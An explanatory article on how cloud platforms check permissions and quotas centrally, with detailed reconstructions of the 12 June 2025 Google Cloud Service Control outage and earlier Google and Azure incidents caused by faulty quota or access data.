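# Outages of centralized quota and authorization services in cloud platforms

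## How a cloud platform checks permissions and quotas on each request

A cloud platform, such as Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure, rents out computing from large data centers. Customers send requests over the internet to start machines, store files and run databases. Before the platform acts on a request, software checks it against stored rules about who may do what and how much each customer may use. The operator manages these rules centrally and copies them to every region where it has data centers. If this software breaks, the platform can refuse legitimate requests worldwide, as Google Cloud did on 12 June 2025.

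The policy-checking service is the software that tests each request, and its running copies together form the enforcement layer. It reads stored rules, permissions and limits, called policy data, which are distinct from its code. The enforcement layer is part of the platform's control plane, the systems that create, change and authorize resources. The data plane does the work itself, such as running machines and serving stored files. During a control-plane failure, machines that are already running can often continue even though nobody can start new ones, as BTW Media noted in its account of the June 2025 outage.

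Designers of AI chips have a reason to study these checks because some proposals would have each chip enforce rules in a similar way, by testing its work against rules that a central authority updates. A faulty rule could then stop lawful computing across the whole fleet of chips, and a chip that cannot obtain its rules would have to either keep running or stop.

### One request, from arrival to approval

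Suppose an engineer named Bob asks Google Cloud for a virtual machine (a computer defined in software that runs on shared hardware) with eight Nvidia H100s, which are accelerator chips for training and running AI models. He wants it in us-central1, Google's region in Iowa. A region is a geographic group of data centers designed to fail independently of other regions. Bob's request includes a credential and names a project, the account unit to which Google attaches permissions, billing and limits.

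| Step | Question | Data the step reads | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Who is making the request? | The credential and the records needed to verify it | Invalid credential |
| Account status | Is the project active and paying? | Project, billing and service records | Billing disabled |
| Authorization | May Bob create machines in this project? | Permissions and group memberships | Permission denied |
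| Quota check | Would eight more accelerators break a limit? | Limits and current usage | Quota exceeded |
| Admission | Did every check pass? | The results of the steps above | An error goes back to Bob |

This is the logical order, but a platform may combine several steps in one call. Google Cloud's *Admission Control* describes a call in which the service that received the request sends the caller's network address, the operation, the time, the target resource and the permission that the operation needs. The call checks the account's status, authenticates and authorizes the caller, and writes an entry in the audit log. An empty reply means that the request passes. Otherwise the reply contains an error, which the service returns to the customer. Google builds its own cloud services on the same foundation, so almost everything the platform does must first pass checks of this kind.

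Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that person may do. In slides on Zanzibar, Google's permission system, Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) give a sample authorization question, "Can Bob create a VM under Cloud Project Z?", and a stored fact that would help answer it, that a certain group manages the project. The software looks for a permission that names Bob directly and also follows group memberships, which may nest several levels deep, for a chain that connects him to the project. Authorization can fail while authentication still works. In *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), ThousandEyes inferred from outside measurements that during the June 2025 outage Google could still identify users but could not determine what they were allowed to do.

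A quota is a limit on how much of a resource or service a customer or an internal system may use. Some quotas cap a rate, such as requests per minute. Bob's request runs into the other sort, which caps a count, and Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas* sets two such caps for accelerators: one for each chip model in each region, and one for all models in all regions together. Let *r* be the number of H100s that the project already holds in Iowa and *R* its limit there. Let *g* be the number of accelerators of every type that it holds worldwide and *G* its global limit. Bob gets past the quota check only if

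*r* + 8 ≤ *R* and *g* + 8 ≤ *G*.

A request for more than four H100s in Iowa would fail if the project had only four left under its global cap, even if it had room for sixteen more in that region. Google gives a similar example for CPUs, in which a customer with 48 left in a region and 32 left globally can start only 32.

The quota check reads current usage, which changes whenever a machine starts or stops, and limits, which are policy data and rarely change. A single limit can depend on several values. For request rates, Google Cloud's *Rate Limiting* combines a default, an override by the service operator and an override by the customer, and the customer's override can only lower the limit. A mistake in any of these values, or in the usage count, can cause the check to reject a request that should pass.

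Once all the checks succeed, the platform admits the request and looks for free hardware. A quota doesn't reserve hardware, so a region may have run out of H100s while Bob still has plenty of quota for them. If eight are free, his machine starts and the data plane takes over.

### Why the rules are central and the copies local

A global cap is one reason an operator wants a single set of rules and shared records across regions. Suppose a customer has a limit of 32 accelerators on a platform with ten regions. If each region enforced that limit independently, the customer could start 320. If the operator instead gave each region a fixed share, the customer could use only about three accelerators in each region and could not start a machine that needs more. Google says it places global processor caps on some new accounts to protect its own systems and other users.

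Permissions raise the same issue. Microsoft globally stores Azure's role assignments, the records of who may do what, so that customers can reach their resources regardless of the region they created them in. Deleting an assignment removes the access everywhere, as an employer would want when dismissing an administrator.

Operators copy each change in the permission and quota data to every region, often within seconds, and the checking software reads the nearest copy. This is called global replication. If the checks ran on a single central database instead, every request would have to wait for a round trip to it, possibly across an ocean, and a broken link would stop all work in the regions it cut off.

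*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes a system of this design that holds permissions for hundreds of Google services, including Cloud, Drive and YouTube. At the time, it stored more than two trillion records, each linking a user or a group to an object. The engineers could not divide the records by geography, because a check on any object may come from anywhere, so they kept a full copy in each of more than 30 locations. Copying suits this traffic because checks far outnumber changes to the records. In one week of December 2018, checks peaked at about 4.2 million a second and changes at about 25,000 a second.

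Copies of permission data can be out of date, however, and a check against an old copy can give access to someone who has lost it. In an example from Pang and colleagues, Alice removes Bob from a document and then asks Charlie to add new text to it. A server with an old copy of the permissions would show Bob the new text. Zanzibar prevents this by storing a time marker with each version of the document and requiring checks on that version to use permission data at least as recent as the marker. Checks with markers more than ten seconds old are about a hundred times as common as checks with newer ones, and a regional copy is usually recent enough to answer them. Zanzibar answered 95% of checks within about 10 milliseconds. By Google's own measurements, it was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years, which means less than two minutes of worldwide downtime per quarter.

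AWS checks every operation on its platform through its permission service, Identity and Access Management (IAM). According to AWS, customers of all its commercial regions change their permissions through one system in northern Virginia, called the IAM control plane, which sends the changes to an independent, read-only copy in each region. These copies, called the IAM data plane, handle requests from their own regions. If a region loses contact with Virginia, customers can keep using long-term access keys indefinitely and can keep obtaining new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours, but they may be unable to add or remove permissions. AWS therefore advises them to prepare fallback plans that rely on permissions they already have.

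In this design, a region that is cut off runs on its last known good policy, which is the most recent policy data that worked, kept locally for use when new data is bad or missing. Bad data is harder to handle than missing data because replication copies faulty rules to every region along with valid ones. A regional copy then helps only if the software can recognize the fault and keep the older version.

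### Two routes for a change

Engineers change the enforcement layer either by releasing new code or by writing new policy data. They usually release code in stages, starting with a small part of the system and widening the release only if no fault appears. They may also put new code behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it on or off without a new release. Policy data often skips these stages. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page that carries Google's own incident report, describes both kinds of change to Service Control, the core of Google's policy-checking service, which runs separately in each region and reads a regional database. Google released Service Control's code region by region, but a change to its quota data reached all the regional databases within seconds.

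The difference in speed between code rollouts and data updates is dangerous because a fault may need both code and data to appear. A latent bug is a fault in released code that has no effect until particular data or load triggers it. For example, a checker that cannot handle an empty limit runs normally as long as every limit has a value, so a staged rollout will pass it in one region after another if none of them yet holds an empty limit. When an empty limit reaches every region, the result may be a crash loop, in which the checker repeatedly reads the limit, crashes and restarts.

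Policy data can spread more slowly than this. Permission changes typically take two minutes to spread and can take seven or longer, according to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*. Google also phases in changes to its default quotas, so a customer may temporarily see a new limit of 300 while the limit in force is still 200. Operators choose near-instant replication for some kinds of data because a slow change leaves old permissions usable and lets regions enforce different limits.

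### When no verdict comes

If a service gets no answer from the checker, it must still admit or refuse the request. Admitting it is called failing open, and refusing it is called failing closed. If the quota system is down and the service fails open, Bob gets his eight accelerators without a quota check. If the permission system is down and the service fails closed, he gets none, because no software can confirm that he is allowed to request them.

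Google's documentation directs services to fail open on rate limits, letting requests through when the limiter is unavailable, because most customers stay below their limits anyway and an outage of the limiter should not become an outage of the service. Google Cloud's *Method* page for the quota call requires the calling service to do this, and Google may inject false errors into the replies so that no service comes to depend on the quota system. Permission checks instead fail closed, so a service denies access when it gets no answer. The Zanzibar paper lists high availability as a goal because services without an explicit authorization "would be forced to deny their users access". One program may check both quotas and permissions. If a quota bug crashes that program, the calling services also lose the permission decision, and failing open on quota checks no longer helps them.

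Two measures make the choice less stark. First, services can reuse recent results. Google Cloud's *Method* page for the general check recommends keeping each result for 60 seconds, and for much longer if the checker starts to return server errors. This protects repeated operations better than Bob's first request for a new machine, which has no earlier result to reuse. Second, operators can build a bypass switch that turns off one check in an emergency. Google calls its own a "red button".

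### Three ways the layer can fail

The simplest failure is when the checking service crashes. It returns no result, so customers see server errors or their requests time out. This happened in June 2025, when a policy record with blank fields put Service Control into a crash loop in every region.

A checker can also work as intended but enforce wrong data. If someone enters 0 as Bob's H100 limit instead of 64, the checker refuses his request with an ordinary quota error. This doesn't trigger an alarm for crashes, and the error message leads Bob to look for a problem in his own usage. Failing open doesn't help, because it allows requests only when the checker gives no answer, and here it gave one. Wrong data can also make the checker allow requests it should refuse, which is more likely to show up as a security or billing problem than as an outage.

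Finally, the checker may lose a resource it needs, such as a database, a network link or its own computing capacity. Google's general check has separate error codes for when the systems that look up projects, billing and service status are unavailable. Google Cloud reported that a configuration change on 27 February 2026 reduced the capacity of the safety filter that serves all its Gemini AI models, and customers received overload errors for almost two hours.

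One of these failures can cause another. In December 2020, according to BTW Media, Google's automated quota management wrongly cut the capacity of the company's central identity system, which performed authentication. A crash can also lead to a shortage. When thousands of copies of a checker restart at the same moment, they all read their policy data at once and may overload the database that holds it, which engineers call a herd effect. The usual defense is randomized exponential backoff, in which each copy waits a random time before it tries again, and longer after each failure, so that the attempts spread out. Service Control lacked it in June 2025, and in Iowa the restarting copies overloaded their database after Google had already switched off the faulty check.

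## The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025: the company's report and outside measurements

On 12 June 2025 Google's policy-checking service crashed in every region at almost the same time, and for about three hours customers around the world received errors when they sent requests to Google Cloud. Outsiders know about the cause only from Google, which published a short preliminary report that night and a full incident report the next afternoon. Customers and monitoring companies saw only the effects, but they logged them minute by minute, so readers can check Google's timeline and its account of what kept running against those logs. Clock times below are in Pacific Daylight Time (UTC−7).

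### The code of 29 May

On 29 May, two weeks before the outage, Google added extra quota checks to Service Control, the core program in its policy-check system, and released the new version one region at a time. The new code had a fault that only a certain kind of policy change could trigger. Nobody made such a change during the rollout, so the new version caused no trouble in any region.

According to the full report, which Ventrata reproduces, the new code lacked a feature flag and adequate error handling. Google has not published the code itself. The lines below illustrate the kind of mistake it described:

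```
rule = policy.extra_quota_rule              # blank in the new record
if usage + request.amount > rule.limit:     # nothing to read: the program crashes
    refuse(request)
```

The blank field left the program with a null pointer, a reference to data that does not exist. A program that tries to follow one normally stops altogether. With both safeguards, the same check might look like this:

```
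if flag_is_on("extra_quota_checks", region, project):
    rule = policy.extra_quota_rule
    if rule is blank or rule.limit is blank:
        alert_engineers(policy)             # skip this check, keep serving
    else if usage + request.amount > rule.limit:
        refuse(request)
```

The crash took down all of Service Control, so services lost its role in authorization as well as its quota check and could not simply fail open.

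Google wrote that a feature flag would have exposed the problem in staging, a trial run before customers depended on the new code. That is plausible if the trial included the same kind of policy change, which Google did not specify. A flag controls where new code runs but does not produce the malformed record that makes the code fail. If Google had switched the flag on region by region and no blank field had appeared before 12 June, the code would have been live everywhere when one did. The flag would also have helped if most regions still had the feature off that morning. The test for a blank field would have prevented the crash regardless.

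The engineers did include one precaution: a red button, or bypass switch, for the new checks.

### From the first crash to recovery

At about 10:45 on 12 June, a policy change containing unintended blank fields entered the tables that Service Control reads. These tables are stored in Spanner, Google's distributed database, which replicated the change to every region within seconds because quotas apply worldwide. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields during its quota checks and went into a crash loop.

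The table below combines the intervals in the full report with clock times from the preliminary report, which Google (2025) posted on the status page for Workspace, its office software, and from the sixteen notices collected in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025). Google rounded its intervals, so the times through 11:25 and the 13:25 time may be a few minutes off.

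| Time (PDT) | Minutes elapsed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:45 | 0 | The blank fields reach all regions and Service Control starts to crash |
| 10:47 | 2 | Google's engineers are assessing the incident |
| 10:55 | 10 | They have found the cause and are preparing the red button |
| 11:10 | 25 | The red button is ready |
| 11:25 | 40 | The red button is in place everywhere, and smaller regions begin to recover |
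| 11:46 | 61 | Google posts its first public notice |
| 12:48 | 123 | All regions except us-central1 have recovered |
| 13:25 | 160 | Service Control recovers in us-central1 |
| 13:49 | 184 | The incident ends, by the preliminary report |
| 18:18 | 453 | Vertex AI, the last affected product, recovers |

The engineers diagnosed the failure in ten minutes, which is quick for a worldwide outage. They then needed about 15 minutes to prepare the switch and up to 15 more to deploy it, while the bad record had spread in a few seconds. Google did not say why the switch took that long to prepare, given that it had shipped with the code.

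In us-central1, the Iowa region, the disruption lasted 2 hours and 40 minutes. Two of those hours came after the rollout of the switch was complete, because of the herd effect on the policy database. Google's engineers limited how fast new copies of Service Control could start and sent some of the reads to databases that span several regions. Iowa was the worst case but probably not the only one, since Google described the herd effect as a problem in "some of our larger regions". That may be why the last of the other regions recovered as late as 12:48, more than 80 minutes after the switch was in place. This time is uncertain, because Google had already announced at 12:30 that every location except us-central1 had fully recovered.

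The report is also unclear about whether the 2 hours and 40 minutes began with the first crash or with the completed rollout. Iowa would have recovered at about 13:25 in the first case and about 14:05 in the second. Customers' records fit 13:25 better. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) reports that Cloudflare's storage, part of which was hosted by an outside cloud provider, began to recover at 13:23. The AI company Anthropic's success rates were returning to normal at 13:26, according to the notices in IsDown's *Elevated errors on the API, Console and Claude.ai* (2025). At 13:27 Lucidworks, a search software company that keeps its central configuration in us-central1, announced that customers could reach its console again (Lucidworks, *SaaS Platform unavailable*, 2025). Google's own notices lagged behind these, still reporting only signs of recovery in Iowa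 at 14:00.

### Three hours or seven and a half

Published figures for the length of the outage differ by more than a factor of two. The preliminary report gives three hours, from 10:49 to 13:49, while Pingoru gives 7 hours and 27 minutes, from 10:51 to 18:18. Both can be right because they use different end points. Google considered the main failure over by 13:49, though several products still had backlogs. Pingoru's figure includes the time until the last product on the incident page was healthy. Dataflow, which processes streams of data, cleared its backlog at 17:10, and Vertex AI took another hour.

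The starting times vary less. The bad record arrived at about 10:45. Google dated the outage from 10:49 in its preliminary report and from 10:51 in its status notices, and it dated the Workspace incident from 10:58. Gmail, Drive, Meet and most other Workspace programs recovered by 12:48, but AppSheet, a tool for building simple apps, did not recover until 16:00, so the official duration of the Workspace incident is just over five hours.

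Some customers took much longer to recover than Google did. DataStax, which runs databases for other companies, stopped all traffic to its databases in us-central1 at 12:21 because they could not reach their remote storage and the company feared losing data. It reopened the region at 13:36. According to DataStax's *Astra Serverless* (2025), the last databases recovered at 00:52 the next morning, 14 hours after the first crash and more than 11 hours after Service Control had recovered in Iowa.

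The policy-checking service failed for about 40 minutes to two hours in most regions and for 2 hours and 40 minutes in Iowa. Three hours is a fair estimate of how long most of the products built on it were disrupted. Estimates of the cost to customers should also allow for residual problems that continued well after that.

### Measurements from outside

ThousandEyes, a company that tests websites and apps from many places around the world, first detected problems at about 11:00 and judged them mostly over by 13:40. Both times are within 15 minutes of those in Google's timeline. The test requests were reaching the applications, which answered slowly, returned errors or did not answer before the test timed out. This suggests that the network was not at fault.

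The errors varied by service, location and time. Identical requests to Fitbit, the maker of fitness trackers, produced timeouts from some places, code 503 ("service unavailable") from others and normal pages from others. Throughout the outage, Spotify, the music service, returned code 401, which normally means that the requester has not shown valid credentials. Some tests of Spotify also moved back and forth between timeouts, code 403 ("forbidden") and code 500 ("internal error"). The services did not all fail at once, and ThousandEyes described the pattern as "lights dimming" rather than going out.

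ThousandEyes attributed the mix of timeouts and error codes to the state of Service Control in each region. In its account, requests timed out where Service Control was stuck in a crash loop and failed with a 500 error where it crashed partway through a check. Where a copy of the program kept running, it interpreted the blank fields as meaning that the user had no permissions and returned a 401 or 403. ThousandEyes also inferred that corrupted data reached different regions at different times.

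Part of this goes beyond the evidence. Google described a crash in a quota check but did not mention surviving copies that misread blanks as denials, and it said the data had spread within seconds. Outside tests can't show whether such misreadings occurred, because Spotify's own servers send the code that a tester receives, and they may return 401 whenever a call behind them fails. ThousandEyes itself noted that the type of error depended on how each service handled a failed identity check. The staggered start may also have a simpler explanation, since services that were reusing recent results from the checker could have kept working for a while after it crashed.

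The outside measurements are good evidence of when the outage happened, how widespread it was and how it looked to users. They add little about the cause, for which ThousandEyes relied largely on Google's statements.

### What stopped and what kept running

Google listed more than 70 affected cloud products and ten affected Workspace programs. It did not publish the number or share of requests that failed, overall or by region. In its preliminary report, Google described the impact as intermittent trouble reaching its services and added that "existing streaming and IaaS resources were not impacted". IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means rented machines, disks and networks.

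Several customers confirm that machines already running stayed up. Converlens (2025) reported that its application servers and databases on Google Cloud kept working and that its engineers could still reach them. IsDown's *Elevated failures from GCP* (2025) reproduces notices in which MongoDB, a database company, told customers that its existing clusters (groups of machines that together hold a database) were healthy and that only changes to clusters on Google Cloud would be delayed. Lucidworks said the search engine it manages for customers also worked throughout the outage because the engine's core functions make no calls to Google Cloud's programming interfaces (APIs).

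A machine that stays up can still be unable to do its job if the work requires a call that Google must approve. In this outage, that work most often involved stored data. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, keeps files in Google Cloud Storage, where every read or write requires such a call. Kyrala (2025), in *Incident Review*, recorded a complete outage of GitLab Pages, which serves websites from those files, along with failed uploads and high error rates in the registry from which programmers download packaged software. GitLab had spread its systems over three zones, which are separate sets of facilities meant to fail independently. The outage hit all three equally, so its engineers had nowhere to move the traffic.

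Customers' data planes therefore also failed in places, even if the machines kept running. Confluent (2025), which runs Kafka, a system for passing streams of messages between programs, reported intermittent read and write failures and no access to historical data. By 13:52 reads and writes worked again everywhere outside us-central1, but customers still had trouble creating new resources. MongoDB's clusters were healthy, but queries to its archive on Google Cloud sometimes failed. The preliminary report's sentence about existing resources is accurate for bare machines, but customers could easily find it too reassuring.

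Google's quota bug most consistently disrupted the creation of new resources, and at some companies it did so even for customers using rival clouds such as AWS and Azure. Elastic (2025), another search company, first found that customers could not create projects on Google Cloud, and 22 minutes later that they could not create them on any cloud. MongoDB warned of delays to new clusters on every provider because of failures in its CAPTCHA, the test that separates people from bots.

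### How the failure reached Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that delivers websites and protects them from attack. Many of its products keep their settings and login data in a storage service called Workers KV, which holds recently used values in caches around the world and everything else in a central store. Hartman and Desai reported that 90.22% of requests to Workers KV failed. Most of the requests that succeeded did so because a cache already held the value.

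Cloudflare did not name the outside provider whose failure caused its outage. Hicks, in *ITOps Lessons From Outages at Google Cloud and OpenAI*, concluded that part of Cloudflare's central store appeared to run on Google Cloud. The timing supports this conclusion. Cloudflare's incident began at 10:52, a few minutes after the first crashes at Google, and its storage started to recover within minutes of the recovery in Google's Iowa region.

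Until early 2025, Cloudflare's Workers KV wrote each value to two outside providers and could serve requests when one of them was down. Robinson and Trautmann write in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* that keeping the two in sync had become difficult, and that one had high error rates. Cloudflare dropped that provider as a temporary measure while it built its own storage, knowing that this raised the risk. The remaining provider failed on 12 June.

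The effect on each product depended on whether it admitted or refused requests without its data. Access, which controls employees' logins to their companies' applications, fails closed, so it refused every login that depended on a user's identity. Machines could still log in with fixed tokens or certificates. Gateway, which filters a company's internet traffic, also fails closed, so that traffic cannot bypass the customer's rules during an outage. Customers who routed their traffic through Gateway's proxy could not connect.

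Cloudflare turned on bypass switches it had prepared for Turnstile, its test for telling people from bots, which let visitors proceed. While the switches were on, an attacker could have reused a valid Turnstile token, which the service normally prevents. WARP, the program that connects employees' devices to Cloudflare's network, has an override for disconnecting them in an emergency, but the override was useless because it depended on Workers KV.

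Retries also made this outage worse. Disconnected devices kept trying to register, and the extra load disturbed ordinary web traffic in São Paulo, Philadelphia, Atlanta and Raleigh. At 12:32 engineers began dropping identity requests to reduce the load on Workers KV. When the storage came back, so many services refilled their caches at once that they hit its rate limits. Cloudflare's service levels returned to normal at 13:28. The company's headline figure for the outage is 2 hours and 28 minutes, but its timeline gives 2 hours and 36 minutes.

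Most of Cloudflare's services for ordinary websites, including looking up their addresses and serving cached pages, were not directly affected, but companies that had built on Workers KV had problems. Optimizely's *Third Party vendor outage affecting DXP and Graph services* (2025) traced trouble in its web publishing products to Cloudflare's storage service, so the effects of the blank fields passed through at least three companies before reaching Optimizely's customers.

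### An hour without a status page

Google posted its first public notice at 11:46, about an hour after the crashes began. By then its engineers had known the cause for about 50 minutes and had finished rolling out the red button. Google said the notice was late because the outage had also taken down the status page's infrastructure. Pinecone, a database company, had a notice up at 10:55. Its title is now *Google Cloud outage impacting all GCP clusters, Inference, Assistant, and control plane* (2025), though the company may have written that title later.

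Kyrala noted that during that hour Google's status page still showed green while 17 or more alarms went off within minutes. GitLab's engineers could not open a support case because the web console for doing so was down, so they wrote to Google on Slack at 11:32. GitLab's handbook, which contained the instructions for escalating an incident, was offline because the company publishes it through its own Pages service. Staff struggled to remember whom to contact and which customer number to give. The measurements of the outage also had gaps because GitLab stored them in Google Cloud Storage.

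Lucidworks had a similar experience. At 11:06 it lost its internal monitoring on Google Cloud and its access to the console, and had to report the problem through a channel not meant for incidents. Google acknowledged that customers who ran their monitoring on its platform had no signal of the outage. Some damage could also persist unnoticed after the outage. In the post *Google Cloud Services experiencing issues impacting GCS products*, Google community manager matthewnichols (2025) warned users of the company's security software that they might have to reload their data for 10:51 to 13:45.

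### AI services

Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models, was the last product to recover. Requests to some of the hosted models in Model Garden, Google's model catalog, kept returning server errors. In the notices that Pingoru collected, Google said at 17:06 that it expected these errors to last until 22:00, but reported at 17:59 that it had fully resolved them at 17:05. Two regions, europe-west1 in Belgium and asia-southeast1 in Singapore, still lacked their normal capacity for serving models but regained it by 18:18.

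Google reported that Service Control had recovered in both of those regions by 12:48, so Vertex AI was short of capacity there for up to five and a half hours after the policy checks worked again. Google gave no explanation specific to Vertex AI, writing in its full report only that some products took longer "depending upon their architecture".

Other AI services failed to different degrees. At 11:54 Anthropic told users that they could not upload images or files but that text-only requests would probably work. Errors then rose for all its models, according to IsDown, before text requests to its chatbot, Claude, became reliable again at about 12:52. On Cloudflare's AI platform, Workers AI, every request to a model failed throughout the incident. Hartman and Desai attributed this to Workers KV, which supplies the configuration and routing information for AI requests. Some Lucidworks customers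 have search pages that combine keyword matching with an AI model that compares meanings. When the model became unreachable, the company switched those pages to keywords alone, which kept them working but made the results less relevant.

### Where the blank fields came from

Google described the trigger in four ways in little more than a day. In its first public notice, quoted in Workspot's *GCP Service Alert* (2025), Google attributed the outage to an "Identity and Access Management Service Issue". SiliconANGLE's *Identity and access management failure in Google Cloud causes widespread internet service* (2025) likewise attributed it to a misconfiguration in that system. The access management failure was probably a symptom, since customers' permission requests also have to pass through Service Control. In the early afternoon, Google's staff spoke of "an incorrect change to our API endpoints",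 both in the post by matthewnichols and to GitLab directly. That night, Google attributed the outage to an "invalid automated quota update" in its preliminary report. The full report describes a policy change with unintended blank fields.

The last two descriptions are compatible, because quota limits are a kind of policy data and a program that updates quotas automatically would do so by writing policy changes. Such a program probably wrote a defective record on the morning of 12 June, but Google did not confirm this. The full report does not call the policy change automated or identify the person or program that made it. After the recovery Google froze "manual policy pushes", which shows that employees could also write policies by hand, but not that anyone did so that day.

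Google also did not explain why its systems accepted the record. A database can reject an entry that lacks a required value, and the program that writes an entry can check it first. Perhaps neither check existed, or one existed and failed. The fields may also have been optional, because policies written before 29 May had no use for them. In that case, blank fields would have been valid in the database and caused a problem only in the new code.

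Each of these explanations would require a different repair: a fix to the program that writes quotas, a stricter database, or a clearer agreement between the teams that write policies and the team that reads them. The repairs Google promised mostly concern how Service Control handles bad data and how fast such data can spread, and Google doesn't identify the source of the record in any of them. GitLab, ThousandEyes and the other outside observers can't identify it either, because they learned the cause from Google.

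## Incident reports: correct software enforcing wrong quota or access data

In June 2025, blank fields crashed the program that read them. In other outages, the software worked correctly, but its quota or access data was wrong, out of date or missing. Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the operators' incident reports, in which they usually also explain why safeguards did not help.

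### Old permissions kept in use, March 2020

Google Cloud's permission service, IAM, stores permissions in a distributed database and relies heavily on caches. According to Google (2020), one process applies changes to the database as they arrive, and another updates it in batches. If the first process falls too far behind, IAM serves old data.

On 26 March 2020, a bulk update of group memberships changed far more permissions than Google had expected, because permissions can depend on group membership. The changes formed a long queue, and a latent bug in the cache servers slowed processing further until the servers ran out of memory. Requests to IAM then timed out.

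The fallback to old data should have reduced the impact, since permissions a few hours old are usually still correct. It presumably failed because servers that had run out of memory could not return old data either. At 17:34 Pacific time, 80 minutes after the trouble began, engineers restarted the cache servers with more memory and a setting that let them serve a snapshot from before the bulk update, in effect installing a last known good policy by hand. Other regions began to fail at 18:49, and the same fix restored them by 19:42. The emergency changes themselves pushed error rates to 100% in places while they rolled out. Google later promised to make such changes possible without restarting the servers.

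The errors lasted about three and a half hours and affected most regions, but IAM kept using old group memberships for about 14 hours. Google said the membership data was roughly four hours out of date when the incident began at 16:14 and up to nine hours out of date at 21:13. Both figures put the last update shortly after noon, so at least part of the platform was probably using the same outdated copy throughout those five hours. Permissions that customers had granted directly to individuals stayed current.

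The outdated permissions mainly affected customers who were setting up something new. Customers could not deploy programs from recently created projects on Cloud Run, a hosting service, because the old data did not contain those projects' permissions. Customers worldwide had trouble creating databases in Cloud SQL until 06:05 the next day. Healthy existing Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run packaged programs, were unaffected.

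The delay also created a security risk, since anyone a customer removed from a group that afternoon may have kept the group's access until the next morning. Google listed error rates for about 30 products but did not report how many requests IAM allowed that it should have refused.

### A usage figure of zero, December 2020

Google's User ID Service keeps a unique identifier for every account and handles the credentials that show a user has logged in. In October 2020 engineers registered it with a new quota system but left parts of the old one in place, which incorrectly reported the service's usage as 0. A grace period on quota enforcement hid the mistake until it expired on 14 December, when automated quota software cut the service's quota because of the incorrect figure, according to Google's report, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*.

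The quota governed storage for the account database, according to SiliconANGLE (2020). This database uses Paxos, a method for coordinating updates, to keep several copies consistent. After the quota cut, the lead copy could no longer write, and the account data soon counted as out of date. For security reasons, the User ID Service does not use outdated data to answer requests, so it began rejecting them.

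Google had two safeguards against such a mistake. Its automated checks blocked many kinds of unintended quota change, but none covered a single service reporting zero load. The grace period gave engineers weeks to notice that one of the company's busiest services appeared to use nothing, but such a delay only helps if somebody checks the pending change against actual usage before it takes effect. The delay also meant that by December, the October change was no longer an obvious candidate for the cause.

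Li (2020) reports in *Google fully explains what caused Monday's multi-service outage* that users noticed trouble at 03:47 Pacific time and an alert reached engineers a minute later. By 04:08 they knew the cause. They turned off quota enforcement in one data center at 04:22, saw a quick improvement and did the same everywhere at 04:27. Error rates were normal by 04:33. Nothing in the published report suggests that the account data was damaged, which may explain why the service recovered so soon after engineers turned off enforcement.

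For those 47 minutes, credential issuance and account lookups failed for every Google user account, according to the statement in The Interface (2020). Gmail, Drive and the other Workspace programs were down throughout. Cloud customers were less affected if their systems did not depend on Google's login. Google wrote, as quoted by CISO MAG, that most of its authenticated services had control plane errors but that products otherwise worked normally, with listed exceptions. One exception was Cloud Storage, where the problems affected about 15% of requests, all of which used particular authentication methods. This degraded several of GitLab's functions, including its registry of packaged software and the attachments on users' reports, according to GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020).

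In March, Google's engineers set IAM to accept old permissions, which ended most of the errors but left revoked access in force for hours. In December, by contrast, the User ID Service rejected old account data by design, which removed the risk of accepting a revoked credential but locked out everyone.

### Access lists cut short, May 2021

Google's internal programs also need permission to use one another. The company keeps these permissions in access lists, stored as signed files in a lock service, which is a very reliable store that programs use to coordinate their work. A separate program writes the current membership of each group to these files.

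On 20 May 2021 the writing program received an incomplete snapshot of the lists. Google (2021) attributed this to a latent concurrency bug, a fault that appears only when operations overlap in a particular order. The program treated each missing member as a deliberate removal and deleted access files. A safety check should have prevented the deletions, but an update had accidentally disabled it in some data centers.

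The program passed the shortened lists to the next stage, which correctly rejected them. Google's description is brief, but the program seems to have already deleted the good files by then, so the rejection could not restore access. The signatures did not help either, because a signature can confirm which program wrote a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that a list is complete.

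The outage began at 05:25 Pacific time. Engineers found the incomplete snapshot at 06:07 and started shutting down the faulty jobs worldwide at 06:21. Restoring what those jobs had deleted took almost ten more hours. Engineers began restoring the most important lists by hand at 07:44 and finished the last one at 16:10, which gives the official duration of 10 hours and 45 minutes. Most customers had a shorter outage. Of the products with an end time in Google's final report, the last recovered at 12:40.

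London was affected most. Errors there reached 100% in the AI Platform's back end and 95% in Cloud Storage, while only about 5% of projects using BigQuery, a data-analysis service, had problems. Attempts to create a Cloud SQL database failed 69% of the time across 15 regions, but existing databases had no significant connection problems. Changes to load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, were delayed everywhere for almost four hours. The service that checks customers' own permissions was almost unaffected, with an error rate in London below 0.01%, but some of the internal programs that had to carry out customers' requests could no longer reach one another.

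### A security policy on the wrong storage accounts, February 2026

Microsoft runs a recurring job on Azure that turns off anonymous access to its own storage accounts, so that outsiders cannot read them by accident. A few accounts need anonymous access, including some that hold extensions, small programs that a virtual machine downloads during setup to configure, secure or monitor itself. On 2 February 2026 the job turned off anonymous access to these accounts too. In its final review, published in *Azure status history* (2026), Microsoft blamed a data synchronization problem in the logic that selects the job's targets.

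The job ran region by region and assessed each region's health along the way, a safeguard that Google's quota data lacked in June 2025. A defect in that assessment, which Microsoft did not describe, let the wrong target list spread quickly to many regions. This type of fault is easy to miss anyway, because machines that are already running don't need to download their extensions again. Errors appear only when customers create machines, add more or change existing ones.

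The problems began at 18:03 UTC, and monitoring detected rising failures in some regions at 18:29. Engineers did not connect the problems in different regions until 19:46, and they did not stop the job until 21:18. They tested the repair in one region and then reopened the storage accounts region by region, finishing at about 00:30. For almost six and a half hours, customers could not reliably create or enlarge some services. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs its automated build-and-test jobs on the same infrastructure, and those jobs failed in all regions.

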